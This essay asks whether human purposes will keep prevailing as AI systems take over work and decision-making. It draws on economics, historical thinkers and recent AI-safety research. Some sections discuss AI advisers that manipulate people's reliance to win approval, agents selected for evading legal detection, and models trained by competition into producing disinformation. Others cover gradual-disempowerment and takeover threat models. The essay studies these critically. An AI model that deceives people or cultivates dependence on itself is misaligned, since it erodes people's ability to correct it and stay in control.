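# Whether human purposes will prevail as machines take over thinking and work

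## The question and the ideas it rests on

Machines have done much of the world's heavy work for two centuries, and with artificial intelligence (AI) they now do a growing part of its thinking. Economics, politics and AI research all bear on whether human purposes will prevail as this continues. Human purposes prevail when what happens at large scale still depends on what people want, so that it would change if they wanted something else.

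Suppose a company makes industrial pumps. One AI system designs them, and another picks suppliers, negotiates prices and places orders. Others run the laboratory, where they choose which alloys to test and interpret the results. People own all the shares, and three human directors sign the contracts, accounts and safety certificates. The directors legally control the company, but they may not be able to change what it does. Suppose they want to stop supplying oil fields and make irrigation pumps instead. In one version of the company, the systems redraw the plans within a week and the new pumps ship by spring. In another, the directors cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, every alternative they are shown loses money, and their competitors are willing to keep supplying oil fields. After a month, they sign for the oil-field pumps again. Someone who saw only a year's signed papers might not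 be able to tell which version had produced them.

Whether the company still needs people is a separate question from whether people still decide what it does. A galley needs its chained rowers, who decide nothing. An heir with a competent and obedient steward can decide a great deal about the estate while contributing nothing to it. A good part of the dispute over AI is about whether people in general could live as the heir does, or whether people who are no longer needed eventually stop deciding too.

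### Butler, Turing and Wiener

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, a young English writer living in New Zealand, sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to the Christchurch newspaper The Press under the name "Cellarius". Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that has developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern. In his account, usefulness to man shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He asks who will succeed man as ruler of the earth and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicts that man will in time be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

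Butler's tone is mock-solemn, but he reasons carefully. He expects the machines to treat people well, perhaps better than people fare in their "present wild state", because machines will depend on people to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them. In the future he describes, people are still needed and live comfortably, but they lose control. He says their comfort depends on machines being unable to reproduce without help, and he observes that machinery already takes part in making machinery.

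Butler's letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. He says that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that our servitude has already begun. That goes too far, because people can depend on something and still direct it. They would starve without farming, but they still decide what to plant. Human purposes would stop prevailing only if people could no longer direct the machines they depend on.

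Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's theme almost ninety years later in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. Turing expected resistance from intellectuals who feared for their own jobs. He also argued that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. These remarks don't explain how greater intelligence would lead to control, and clever people often work for less clever ones. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* quotes Turing as calling the prospect of such machines "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and as saying that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

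Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) described an automatic factory run by a central computer, which would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and act through motors and valves. The same computer could do the accounts and most of the clerical work, so he expected it to displace office staff as readily as assembly workers wherever the work required only low-level judgement. He thought the corner grocery and the corner garage would escape because they were too small to afford the machines or their work was too varied.

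Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and held that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its economic conditions. A slave's owner pays for upkeep but no wage, so a free worker who charges more than that upkeep for the same work will lose the job to the slave. If a machine replaces the slave, the cost of running it becomes the ceiling on the worker's pay. This ceiling exists only where the machine competes with the worker. Wiener states that condition in an earlier passage, which Radical Notes carries in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*: "The key word of this statement is competition."

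Wiener's forecast was wrong. He said he was no expert on the economics, but he guessed that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established, and he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". No such depression came in those years. He had already become less pessimistic by the 1954 edition, after two meetings with business managers who seemed to him alert to the danger. The failed forecast does not refute his argument about price, which applies to workers whom machines can match in every job they might take. The machines of the 1950s and 1960s came nowhere near that, so displaced workers could move to other work.

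### What a worker adds, and what a worker is paid

Economists have exact terms for what Wiener was describing. The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. If nine bakers make 900 loaves a day and a tenth brings the total to 950, the tenth baker's marginal product is 50 loaves. In a competitive labour market, wages tend towards the value of the marginal product, because an employer who pays more loses money on the last hire, and one who pays less loses staff to rivals. If the ten bakers are equally skilled, each therefore earns roughly the value of 50 loaves a day, although they average 95 loaves each and the bakery would produce none without them. Wages can therefore be a poor guide to how much output would be lost if all the workers stopped.

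The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, rather than to the owners of capital, land or computers. It equals *wL*/*Y*, where *w* is the wage, *L* is the number of workers and *Y* is total income. A country that earns $100 billion and pays $60 billion of it in wages has a labour share of 60%. Wages can rise while the labour share falls. If the country's income grows to $1,000 billion and its wage bill to $120 billion, with the same number of workers, the wage doubles but the labour share drops to 12%.

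Whether machines raise or lower wages depends largely on whether they substitute for workers or complement them. A machine is a *substitute* for a worker when it can do the worker's job, as a self-service till does a cashier's. Cheaper machines then reduce what an employer will pay the worker. Machines and workers are *complements* when each makes the other more useful, as a lorry and its driver do, and cheaper machines then raise what an employer will pay.

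Complements also limit how much machines can achieve by themselves. Suppose a software team spends half its hours writing code and half on everything else, such as deciding what to build and trying it out on customers, and suppose that every product needs the two in fixed proportion:

*output* = min(*code*, *everything else*)

Now suppose an AI system makes coding instantaneous. The team can spend all its hours on the other half of the work, so output doubles. Further improvements in coding cannot raise it more. This example comes from the AI researcher Thomas Kwa's discussion of how much AI speeds up AI companies. More generally, if machines cannot speed up the work that takes a fraction *s* of the hours, output can grow by at most a factor of 1/*s*, or tenfold if that fraction is a tenth.

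The people who do that remaining tenth are in a strong position until machines can do it too. An AI system can substitute for a programmer and complement the colleague who decides what to build, and a later version can substitute for both. Optimists about human work generally expect some complementary work to last, while pessimists expect machines to be able to do all of it eventually. Neither side can settle the disagreement by citing what machines could not do last year.

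### Three senses of redundancy

People who say that AI will make workers redundant may mean any of three things. *Dispensable labour* is human work that could stop and barely lower total output. *Unviable labour* pays less than the worker needs to live on. *Detrimental labour* is human involvement that makes the result worse than the machine would produce alone. Each can be true without the others.

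Ana is a purchasing officer at the pump company. She checks the orders that the AI system drafts, and she needs $30,000 a year to live. (Almost any single employee could leave a large company without much effect on its output, so the test of whether her work is dispensable is what would happen if everyone who does it left.)

In a rich enough economy, work that adds a negligible share of output can still pay a comfortable salary. Suppose Ana is one of ten officers who check orders at a company whose output is worth $1 billion a year, and together they catch errors worth $1 million a year. If all ten left, output would fall by only 0.1%, so the company could do without them. But each officer saves the company $100,000 a year, so it can pay Ana $80,000, enough for her to live well, and still come out ahead. Her checking also improves the orders.

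In a variation of this case, the system makes occasional errors so dangerous that the company cannot ship any order until a human officer has checked it. Ana's work is now essential, and it plainly improves the result. But thousands of people who have lost other jobs can do the same check, and they bid the wage down to $15,000. That is half of what she needs, so she can stay in the job only if savings, family or the state make up the difference. Her work is unviable for the same reason that the bakers earned the value of 50 loaves rather than 95.

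In a last variation, the system has become better at purchasing than Ana, and she is wrong more often than right when she overrules it, so her involvement is detrimental. But the law requires a licensed officer to sign every order. Licences are scarce, the pay is $80,000, and purchasing would stop if the officers withdrew, so her work is neither unviable nor dispensable. This depends entirely on the legal requirement. Without it, the company would lose nothing by letting her go, and her work would be dispensable as well as detrimental.

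Wiener's own remarks fall into different categories. His comparison with slave labour describes work that has become unviable, or may become so. He made a stronger claim in a 1949 essay, unpublished at the time and quoted by BeyondTHC, when he warned of a routine factory employee "not worth hiring at any price". Taken literally, the phrase fits only a worker who adds nothing or gets in the way, because anyone who adds even a little is worth hiring at a low enough wage.

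The word "worse" in the definition of detrimental labour also assumes a standard. If Ana strikes out the cheapest supplier because it poisons a river, the order is worse by the company's measure of cost but better by hers. A signature that lowers output may be the only point where someone's wishes can still change the outcome. Whether it gives Ana any influence (the degree to which a change in what people want or decide would change the outcome) depends on whether she can refuse to sign without being overridden.

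### The cyborg economy

A *cyborg economy* is one in which most output comes from people and machines working as one unit. The phrase has no settled definition, and other writers use "cyborg" more literally. Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* summarises the historian Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*, in which wealthy people re-engineer their brains and bodies while everyone who cannot afford the enhancements falls into a "useless class". The economic sense requires no implants. A radiologist who reads a scan that an AI system has marked is part of such a unit, and so is a programmer who spends the day directing software agents.

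The cyborg economy depends on people and machines being complements, so that the pair does better than the machine alone. Once the machine does better by itself, competing firms have a reason to drop the person unless the law or their customers insist on keeping one. Even while the arrangement lasts, the fact that the economy needs people doesn't mean they control it. A warehouse worker who walks where a headset directs is part of a very productive unit but has no say in what it does.

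### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The pump company is imaginary, but AI systems already do parts of the work it hands to them. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. On a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That is a strong result for an assistant, but it failed at least once on more than a third of the questions, which is too often for a buyer whose work nobody checks. Factory work has begun to change as well. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a robotics model from Google DeepMind succeeded in 96% of its attempts to sort parts, as PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The best outside evidence on research comes from METR,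 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent about eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI itself accounted for much of the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. ETV Bharat also quotes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make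 "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

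## What it would mean for human purposes to prevail

The claim that humanity is in control, or is losing control, can mean any of four things. People may be well served, meaning they get what they want or need. They may have influence over what happens. They may hold formal command, a legal or customary right to decide, such as a vote, a title or a signature. Or they may be able to take control back by changing or leaving an arrangement if it worked against them. The directors in the second version of the pump company had formal command but no influence. Their shareholders may still have been well served, because oil-field pumps made money.

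To test whether people influence an outcome, we can ask whether it would have been different had they wanted something different. Getting what they want is not enough, since someone who wants the sun to rise gets their wish every morning without having any influence over it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into its definition of control, which is the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and then reliably achieve them.

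Influence comes in degrees, so it matters how different the other wish is. The pump company's directors might be able to change the colour of the pumps but not the market they sell to. It also matters how many people change their minds. No single voter could have changed the result of an election won by a million votes, but the voters together decided it, so we must apply the test to the group. The outcome also has to move towards the new wish. If a ruler responded to every region's request for a road by closing one, he would be reacting to what people wanted, but nobody would say they had influence.

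Giving up decisions is not always a loss. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. It would be odd to call the players disempowered, since they agree to this and it serves their careers and wellbeing. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI systems that do what people want could even increase people's effective control. The directors in the first version of the pump company have handed over decisions in this way. They would be in trouble only if the systems stopped obeying and nobody could replace those systems, so the ability to take back control is a separate item on the list.

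### Four hard cases

A herd of cattle can be well fed, an heir can have a trustee who decides everything, a minister can always sign what his adviser drafts, and a minority culture can flourish while its influence on the wider society shrinks.

| Case | Well served | Influence | Formal command | Can take control back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | Fed and housed | Almost none | None | No |
| Heir with a trustee | Yes, if the trustee is able and honest | None over the estate | None | Only if the trustee misbehaves |
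| Minister who always signs | Depends on the adviser | Depends on what would happen if he refused | Full | Only if he can judge or replace the advice |
| Minority culture | Yes, in its own art and customs | Over its own life, but little beyond it | Over its own institutions | Within its own institutions |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing them. It compares people in a fully automated economy to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". This slightly understates the influence cattle have. If a herd refuses a new feed or loses weight in a crowded barn, the farmer will change the feed or the barn, because he lives off the animals. Cattle have only this influence, and they would lose it if the farmer stopped needing them.

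The heir in the previous section had a steward who obeyed her. Suppose she instead has a trustee, who manages the estate for her benefit and makes every decision himself. She lives as comfortably as before. But even if she came to love the old woodland and wanted to keep it, he would fell it if he thought she would be better off with the timber money. A court would remove him for theft or neglect, but not for decisions she dislikes, so she can protect her income but cannot use the estate for any purpose of her own.

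The minister is harder to judge because his signatures, like those of the pump company's directors, don't show who decides. His adviser may have learned what he will accept and draft accordingly, so that the minister's wishes shape every page even though he never changes a word. Or the minister may sign whatever he is given. Someone could find out by giving him a draft he ought to object to strongly and seeing whether he signs it.

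Chin and colleagues recount how Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" in May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many Koreans took the slogan, which a generative AI tool had allegedly supplied, as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Seven people reportedly handled the four stages of approval, and some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later, and nobody sent it back for approval. The approvers therefore had formal command over the promotion but no influence over its slogan. Customers had no formal say, but they boycotted the company, and it dismissed its chief executive.

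As their example of a minority culture, Kulveit and colleagues point to many Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate traditional art, spread cultural knowledge more widely and build stronger ties between tribes, yet their cultures are marginal within the states around them. This case shows that a people can gain influence over their own ceremonies while losing it over the laws, prices and land use that determine how they live. Human culture could end up in the same position, with people making more and better art than ever while machines make most of the world's decisions.

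### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative when people stay well off while their economic influence shrinks, and absolute when people struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy as a whole is rich. Suppose output grows from $100 trillion to $10,000 trillion a year, while people's spending grows from $90 trillion to $180 trillion and the operations of machines take up the rest. People would be twice as rich and might feel prosperous, but they would be relatively disempowered because their share of spending would have fallen from 90% to 1.8%.

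People's relative loss could become an absolute one if they had to compete with machines for things in fixed supply, such as land. If people and machine operations each spent the same fraction of their budgets on land, people would end up with 1.8% of it. Whether they could feed themselves from that would depend on how much technology had raised yields. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar competition for energy and raw materials, and think supply chains for human goods might shrink once human customers were a small part of the market.

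Kulveit and colleagues use well-fed cattle to illustrate absolute disempowerment, even though the animals' basic needs seem to be met. The example makes sense if the test is whether people can *secure* their basic needs, because the cattle eat only as long as somebody else finds it worthwhile to feed them. People who lived entirely on payments they could neither enforce nor replace would be in the same position, however generous the payments were.

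Bales draws a similar distinction with different terms. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's power to build decent daily lives, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. He distinguishes both from *domination*, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Disenfranchisement without incapacitation is close to relative disempowerment.

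How long the loss lasts also matters. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a permanent loss that could happen without a disaster and while prosperity continues. AI systems take over important decisions, people gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves, and eventually they have no realistic way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that handing over decisions does not prove the loss is permanent, since people who have delegated a great deal may still have real decision rights, other systems they could switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

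### An adviser that can only talk

An adviser with no power to act seems safe, since anyone can ignore advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out mathematically when that fails. In each round of his model, an AI adviser sends a message. With probability *ε* the person does what the message recommends, and with probability 1 − *ε* they do what they would have done anyway. This *ε* is the person's reliance on the adviser, and it changes with use:

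*next ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

Here *δ* is the rate at which reliance fades with disuse, and *η* is how strongly the latest message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high *η*. If nothing fades and *η* is 0.1, one message takes reliance from 0 to 0.10 and a second takes it to 0.19, because each affects only the behaviour that does not yet follow the advice. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later cannot find the way alone, even though the driver's goals have not changed.

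The model's index of disempowerment is the difference between what the person could have achieved alone at the start and what they can expect now. Both are valued by what the person wanted *at the start*. It has three terms:

*index* = *displacement* + *channel loss* − *benevolence credit*

Displacement measures how much earlier advice has reduced what the person could now achieve alone. Channel loss is the gap between what they could now achieve alone and what they could still guarantee whatever the adviser said. The benevolence credit is how much better they do than that guarantee, since the real adviser may not be the worst possible.

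Suppose Ana, the purchasing officer, could at first have secured a life worth 100 points by her own standards. On her adviser's recommendation, she sells her house and moves. She could now secure only 90 points alone, so displacement is 10. She also follows so much advice that a hostile adviser could hold her to 60, which makes the channel loss 30. Her actual adviser is fairly good, and she gets 85, for a credit of 25. The index is 10 + 30 − 25 = 15, which equals the drop from 100 to 85.

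The index can be zero even when a person has lost power. In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0, and alone they would always choose the hard one. If reliance is 0.3, a hostile adviser could divert them three times in ten, so they can guarantee only 0.7 a round. A kind adviser always recommends the hard task, so they get the full 1 and the index is zero. But they can still guarantee only 0.7, and in Oberman's words "the person could not resist if it stopped". The index therefore measures how well the person is served, while the channel loss is closer to a measure of their inability to take control back. Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that living at another's mercy is a loss of freedom even if the other never interferes.

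An adviser can build reliance without being hostile. Suppose it is rewarded for approval, and people who already rely on it approve of its answers more readily. In one of Oberman's examples, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by at most 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. If the adviser sends the message at the start of a 15-round session, the gains over the next 14 rounds total about 0.097, less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session they total about 0.102, more than the loss. The adviser's best strategy therefore depends on the length of the relationship, even if its reward and character stay the same.

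Testing an adviser once at launch therefore proves little, because later messages change the reliance that the test measured. Oberman finds two safeguards that help somewhat, though neither would get Ana's house back. A fixed cap on reliance limits the channel loss, and wiping the memory of the relationship often enough removes the incentive to build that relationship.

These results are theorems about an adviser with an assumed reward, not measurements of how people behave. In the model, a person either obeys a message or ignores it. This leaves out, for example, a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. The model also holds people's unaided skill constant. Oberman accepts that skill fades with disuse and that neither the cap nor the reset would restore it.

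### When machines shape what people want

The driver still wants to get home, but advice can also change where people want to go. Oberman leaves such changes to future work because they would move the standard his index measures against. If the index kept to people's original wants, it would count every change of mind as damage, including those that come with an education. But if it used their latest wants, an adviser could get a perfect score by persuading people to want whatever it was going to do.

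The influence test has the same weakness. Suppose 70% of a town's residents want a park on the riverfront. Over several years, the AI systems that write their news and answer their questions lead most of them to prefer a data centre. They vote for it and the town builds it. The residents pass the test, because they would have got the park if they had still wanted it on polling day. The sociologist Steven Lukes described this form of power in the 1970s and noted that it is hard to detect because it leaves no grievance behind. Bales does not count it as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of chatbot conversations by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), likewise distinguishes deference to an AI from value judgements that are not authentically the user's own.

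Everyone's wants are shaped by someone, so we can't count only the wants that nobody shaped. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures through most of history. Another test is whether people would approve of how they came by their wants if they saw the whole process. That would expose crude manipulation, but the same process has shaped the people judging it, and a thorough persuader would have secured their approval too.

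A better approach is to apply the influence test one step earlier, by asking whether the townspeople would have chosen differently if they had started out wanting something else, such as a market or a swimming beach. If they would have chosen the data centre whatever they first wanted, then their original wishes made no difference and the vote added nothing. This test is not decisive either, because good teachers bring all their pupils to the same answer in arithmetic, whatever the pupils believed at first. But the pupils can check the sum themselves or ask another teacher. So it matters a great deal whether people still have sources of opinion that the persuading system does not supply, and whether some of them actually change their minds back. These tests do not provide a clean definition, since a society could pass all of them on the day of the vote and still have lost its influence years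 before.

### Whose purposes

People want incompatible things, so no outcome can follow everyone's wishes. The influence test works better here than a measure of satisfaction would. Someone who voted with the losing 49% didn't get what they wanted, but they and people like them had influence, because a small shift of opinion would have reversed the result. A contented subject of a dictator has no influence, even though he gets what he wants.

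It works less well when power is concentrated. Bales defines humanity as keeping its influence as long as humans play a central part in shaping civilisation, and he says that even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" would count. He also describes a small group using AI systems to seize power, which disempowers everyone else. If ten people directed all the world's machines, human purposes would prevail in the sense that a change in what those ten wanted would change the world. For the other eight billion, the result would be much the same as if the machines ruled alone, though it might be better or worse depending on the ten. Anyone who claims that human purposes prevail therefore has to specify whose purposes they mean, and how many people would have to change their minds before anything else changed.

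### Whether humanity ever steered

Some writers deny that humanity has much control to lose. Lee (2021), in *Are We Losing Control?*, calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd". Peter Lunenfeld, who teaches design and media arts at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Pew Research Center that humans are not in charge of important decisions now and "rarely or never have been". Chin and colleagues agree that humanity has no recognised seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and write that its goals emerge from billions of people and institutions acting on one another. They still hold that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat", and cite the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as goals set on its behalf. These examples are weak because, by Chin and colleagues' own definition, setting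 a goal is only half of control.

A stronger reply is that people can influence an outcome without anyone directing it. Nobody is in charge of the world's coffee supply, but if people stopped liking coffee, the plantations would soon grow something else. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the American economy, by Kulveit and colleagues' figures, so a change in people's tastes would change much of what the economy does. The sceptics are right that humanity has little control to lose over outcomes that hardly anyone chose, such as arms races, where each side's wants push towards a result that neither likes. Lunenfeld himself forecasts that existing power structures will take control of AI. Those structures consist of people, so his complaint is partly about whose purposes prevail.

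Kulveit and colleagues also argue that even the worst regimes of the past had to meet some basic human needs. States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they still relied on human labour and cooperation. That gave people some influence over them, and a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Even people who had never had any control over the state had this protection, but they could lose it if the state no longer needed them.

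## Whether competition or people decide where technology goes

People who doubt that humanity has ever steered mostly point to how many people there are and how little they agree. Competition gives the sceptics a more exact argument:

1. Groups such as firms and states compete for things they need, including customers, capital and territory.
2. Some technologies give the groups that use them an advantage.
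3. A group that declines such a technology loses ground to groups that use it, until it adopts the technology as well or no longer matters.
4. So the technologies that spread are the ones that win, whatever people want.

Scholars call views of this kind *technological determinism*, usually as a criticism. The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended one of them, *military–economic adaptationism*, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He holds that economic and military competition confines technology, and the ways of living that grow up around it, to particular paths. This is a special case of *sociotechnical selectionism*, a broader theory in which ways of living vary and something filters most of them out. The filter may be war or bankruptcy, but it may also be taste, law or a design committee's vote, so the broader theory also allows for people's choices.

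In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Dafoe agreed with an old saying among historians that technology only opens a door, and added that competition "forces us through". He pictures layers of filters on what people can do. Someone who wants to make a new kind of art can make it, but spreading it everywhere takes money and the tolerance of other groups. A civilisation must also survive its neighbours' armies, and even one that defeats every neighbour can fail by ruining its own land.

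These layers help explain why scholars disagree. Those who study how a particular machine came about find people arguing over it and conclude that people decide, while those who study centuries find trends that hardly anyone seems able to change. Dafoe compares the second group to someone who notices that the tide follows the moon while colleagues study how wind and thrown stones disturb the water. The colleagues are right about ripples, but they would be wrong to dismiss the tide because nobody has yet explained it.

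Competition is also hard to observe in individual decisions because people anticipate it. Just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane, a finance minister can worry about falling behind even if no rival has done anything. This makes the theory difficult to refute, since almost any decision could be a response to a threat that never arrived. Dafoe concedes that a critic could equally attribute such decisions to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. A good test therefore needs a society that openly declined a useful technology.

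Dafoe's test case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which stopped keeping up with European weapons for about two centuries. He says the shoguns gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns until the country had lost the skill. That overstates it, because gunsmiths went on making matchlocks, which villagers used to scare off wild boar. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon to open Japan to trade. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the new government set out to learn every Western industrial technique it could.

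Japan was free to choose as long as the sea protected it. Dafoe picked this single case because it is unusually clear. Milner and Solstad argue more generally, in *Technological Change and the International System*, that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by other countries, so adoption depends on how hard states are competing.

Even so, competition overrides what people want only where something other than pleasing them decides who wins. Cafés win by serving coffee that people like, so competition among them carries out people's wishes, whereas navies win by sinking ships. The pressure to compete also depends on how far a group falls behind if it declines to adopt a technology. A country that gives up 0.1% of its income for something it values may never notice the loss, but Japan in 1853 had no navy that could stop a steamship.

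### Technology without rivals: Ellul and Winner

Two older writers thought technology escapes control even without competition. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word *technique* for every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, in offices and advertising as much as in engineering. Once someone has shown that one method is measurably better, he argued, people don't really choose it. They still make the decision, but they do so by noting which method measured best, under pressure to be efficient.

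In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. A hospital that installs a system to time patients' waits may start to treat short waits as its purpose. Winner also thought societies drift, because each invention has consequences nobody intended and people respond with further inventions.

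On Dafoe's theory, a world government with no rivals would be free to decline a technology, since nobody could take advantage of its restraint. On Ellul's theory, its officials would still pick the most efficient method every time, and on Winner's, they would still change their goals to fit their systems. A treaty between rivals would therefore help a great deal if Dafoe is right, but little if Ellul is. These theories are hard to test against history because nearly every state has had rivals. Soviet planners faced no competing firms at home and still pursued output figures for their own sake, but they were also arming against the United States.

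Ellul's account is the weakest explanation of the three, because efficiency always means efficiency at something. The most efficient way to get a child to school depends on whether the parents care about speed, cost or safety. Somebody has to choose the measure, and Winner's hospital example shows how people can forget that they chose it. Dafoe argues that so many groups end up with similar measures because groups with other measures lost out to them in competition.

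### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems themselves. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies run many different systems, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever sells.

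The Price equation describes what happens next. If copies resemble their originals exactly, it reduces to:

*change in the average trait* = *covariance of trait and copying rate* / *average copying rate*

Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. If the two kinds start out equally common, and in every round companies make 100 copies for every 100 agents told not to break the law and 110 for every 100 told not to get caught, the second group's share rises from 50% to 52.4% in the first round. That increase of about 0.024 is the covariance between an agent's kind and its copying rate (0.025) divided by the average copying rate (1.05). After fifty rounds the share passes 99%. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters rather than the number of years, and that AI generations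 could be very short.

The sum is correct, but the same equation can give the opposite result. If courts fined companies heavily enough, or customers cared enough about honesty, law-abiding agents would get the 110 copies. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and that selection has made dogs more useful to people. So the argument depends on who does the selecting and what they can see. Hendrycks expects an AI that only appears useful to spread too. He also expects AI systems eventually to design their own successors, and then people would no longer be doing the selecting.

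He uses the word "selfish" for any behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, with or without intent, and he says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. By that standard the combine harvester was selfish too, because it replaced farm workers. Selfish AI systems could therefore be anything from systems that deceive people to machines as useful as good farm equipment. His argument that they would be deceptive rests on the separate claim that deception gives a system an advantage.

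El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience leads language models to produce more harmful content. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, played by another model, chose between two versions of each, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. Another model then checked the output for falsehoods and other harmful content. Across two models and five measures of harm, harmful content rose in nine of the ten cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one version of the training, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

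Most of the other rates were low and changed less. Misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, and disinformation in its social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more direct than it was, because it pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share, which was Llama's, with 22.3% more disinformation, which was Qwen's. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training had taught it something about human buyers.

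The audience in this experiment chose what appealed to it but could not check the facts, and training on those choices produced lies that nobody had asked for. People can therefore do all the selecting themselves and still end up with something they don't want.

### Moloch and the production web

The best-known account of such outcomes is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. It describes *multipolar traps*, in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value. Those who sacrifice it pull ahead, the others follow, and everyone ends up where they started, but without the thing they valued. Alexander takes the name Moloch from a god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". He explains that picturing the system as an agent brings out "the degree to which the system isn't an agent" (quoted in Language Log, *Moloch's bargain*).

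Suppose two competing companies make pumps. If both test their pumps thoroughly, each earns $10 million. If one skips the tests, it earns $13 million and the other earns $6 million. If both skip them, each earns $9 million and the pumps are worse. Whatever the other company does, each earns more by skipping the tests. Competition therefore traps both into skipping them, although both would prefer that both test.

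The blog Nintil replies that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are merely 95% selfish. One way to read this is that each company gives a weight of 5% to the other's profits and 95% to its own. In the example that is far too little. Skipping gains a company $3 million and costs its rival $4 million, so the company would have to give its rival a weight of more than about 43% to prefer testing. A small weight is enough when the gain from skipping is small compared with the rival's loss. If skipping gained only $100,000 and still cost the rival $4 million, a weight of about 2.4% would be enough.

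The AI researcher Andrew Critch extends the trap to a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, competing companies sell software that automates management. Firms that use it pull ahead, so others adopt it, and soon automated firms in materials, construction and manufacturing are trading mostly with one another. He calls this network the *production web*. It can run without input from outside firms, and its companies replace their last human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

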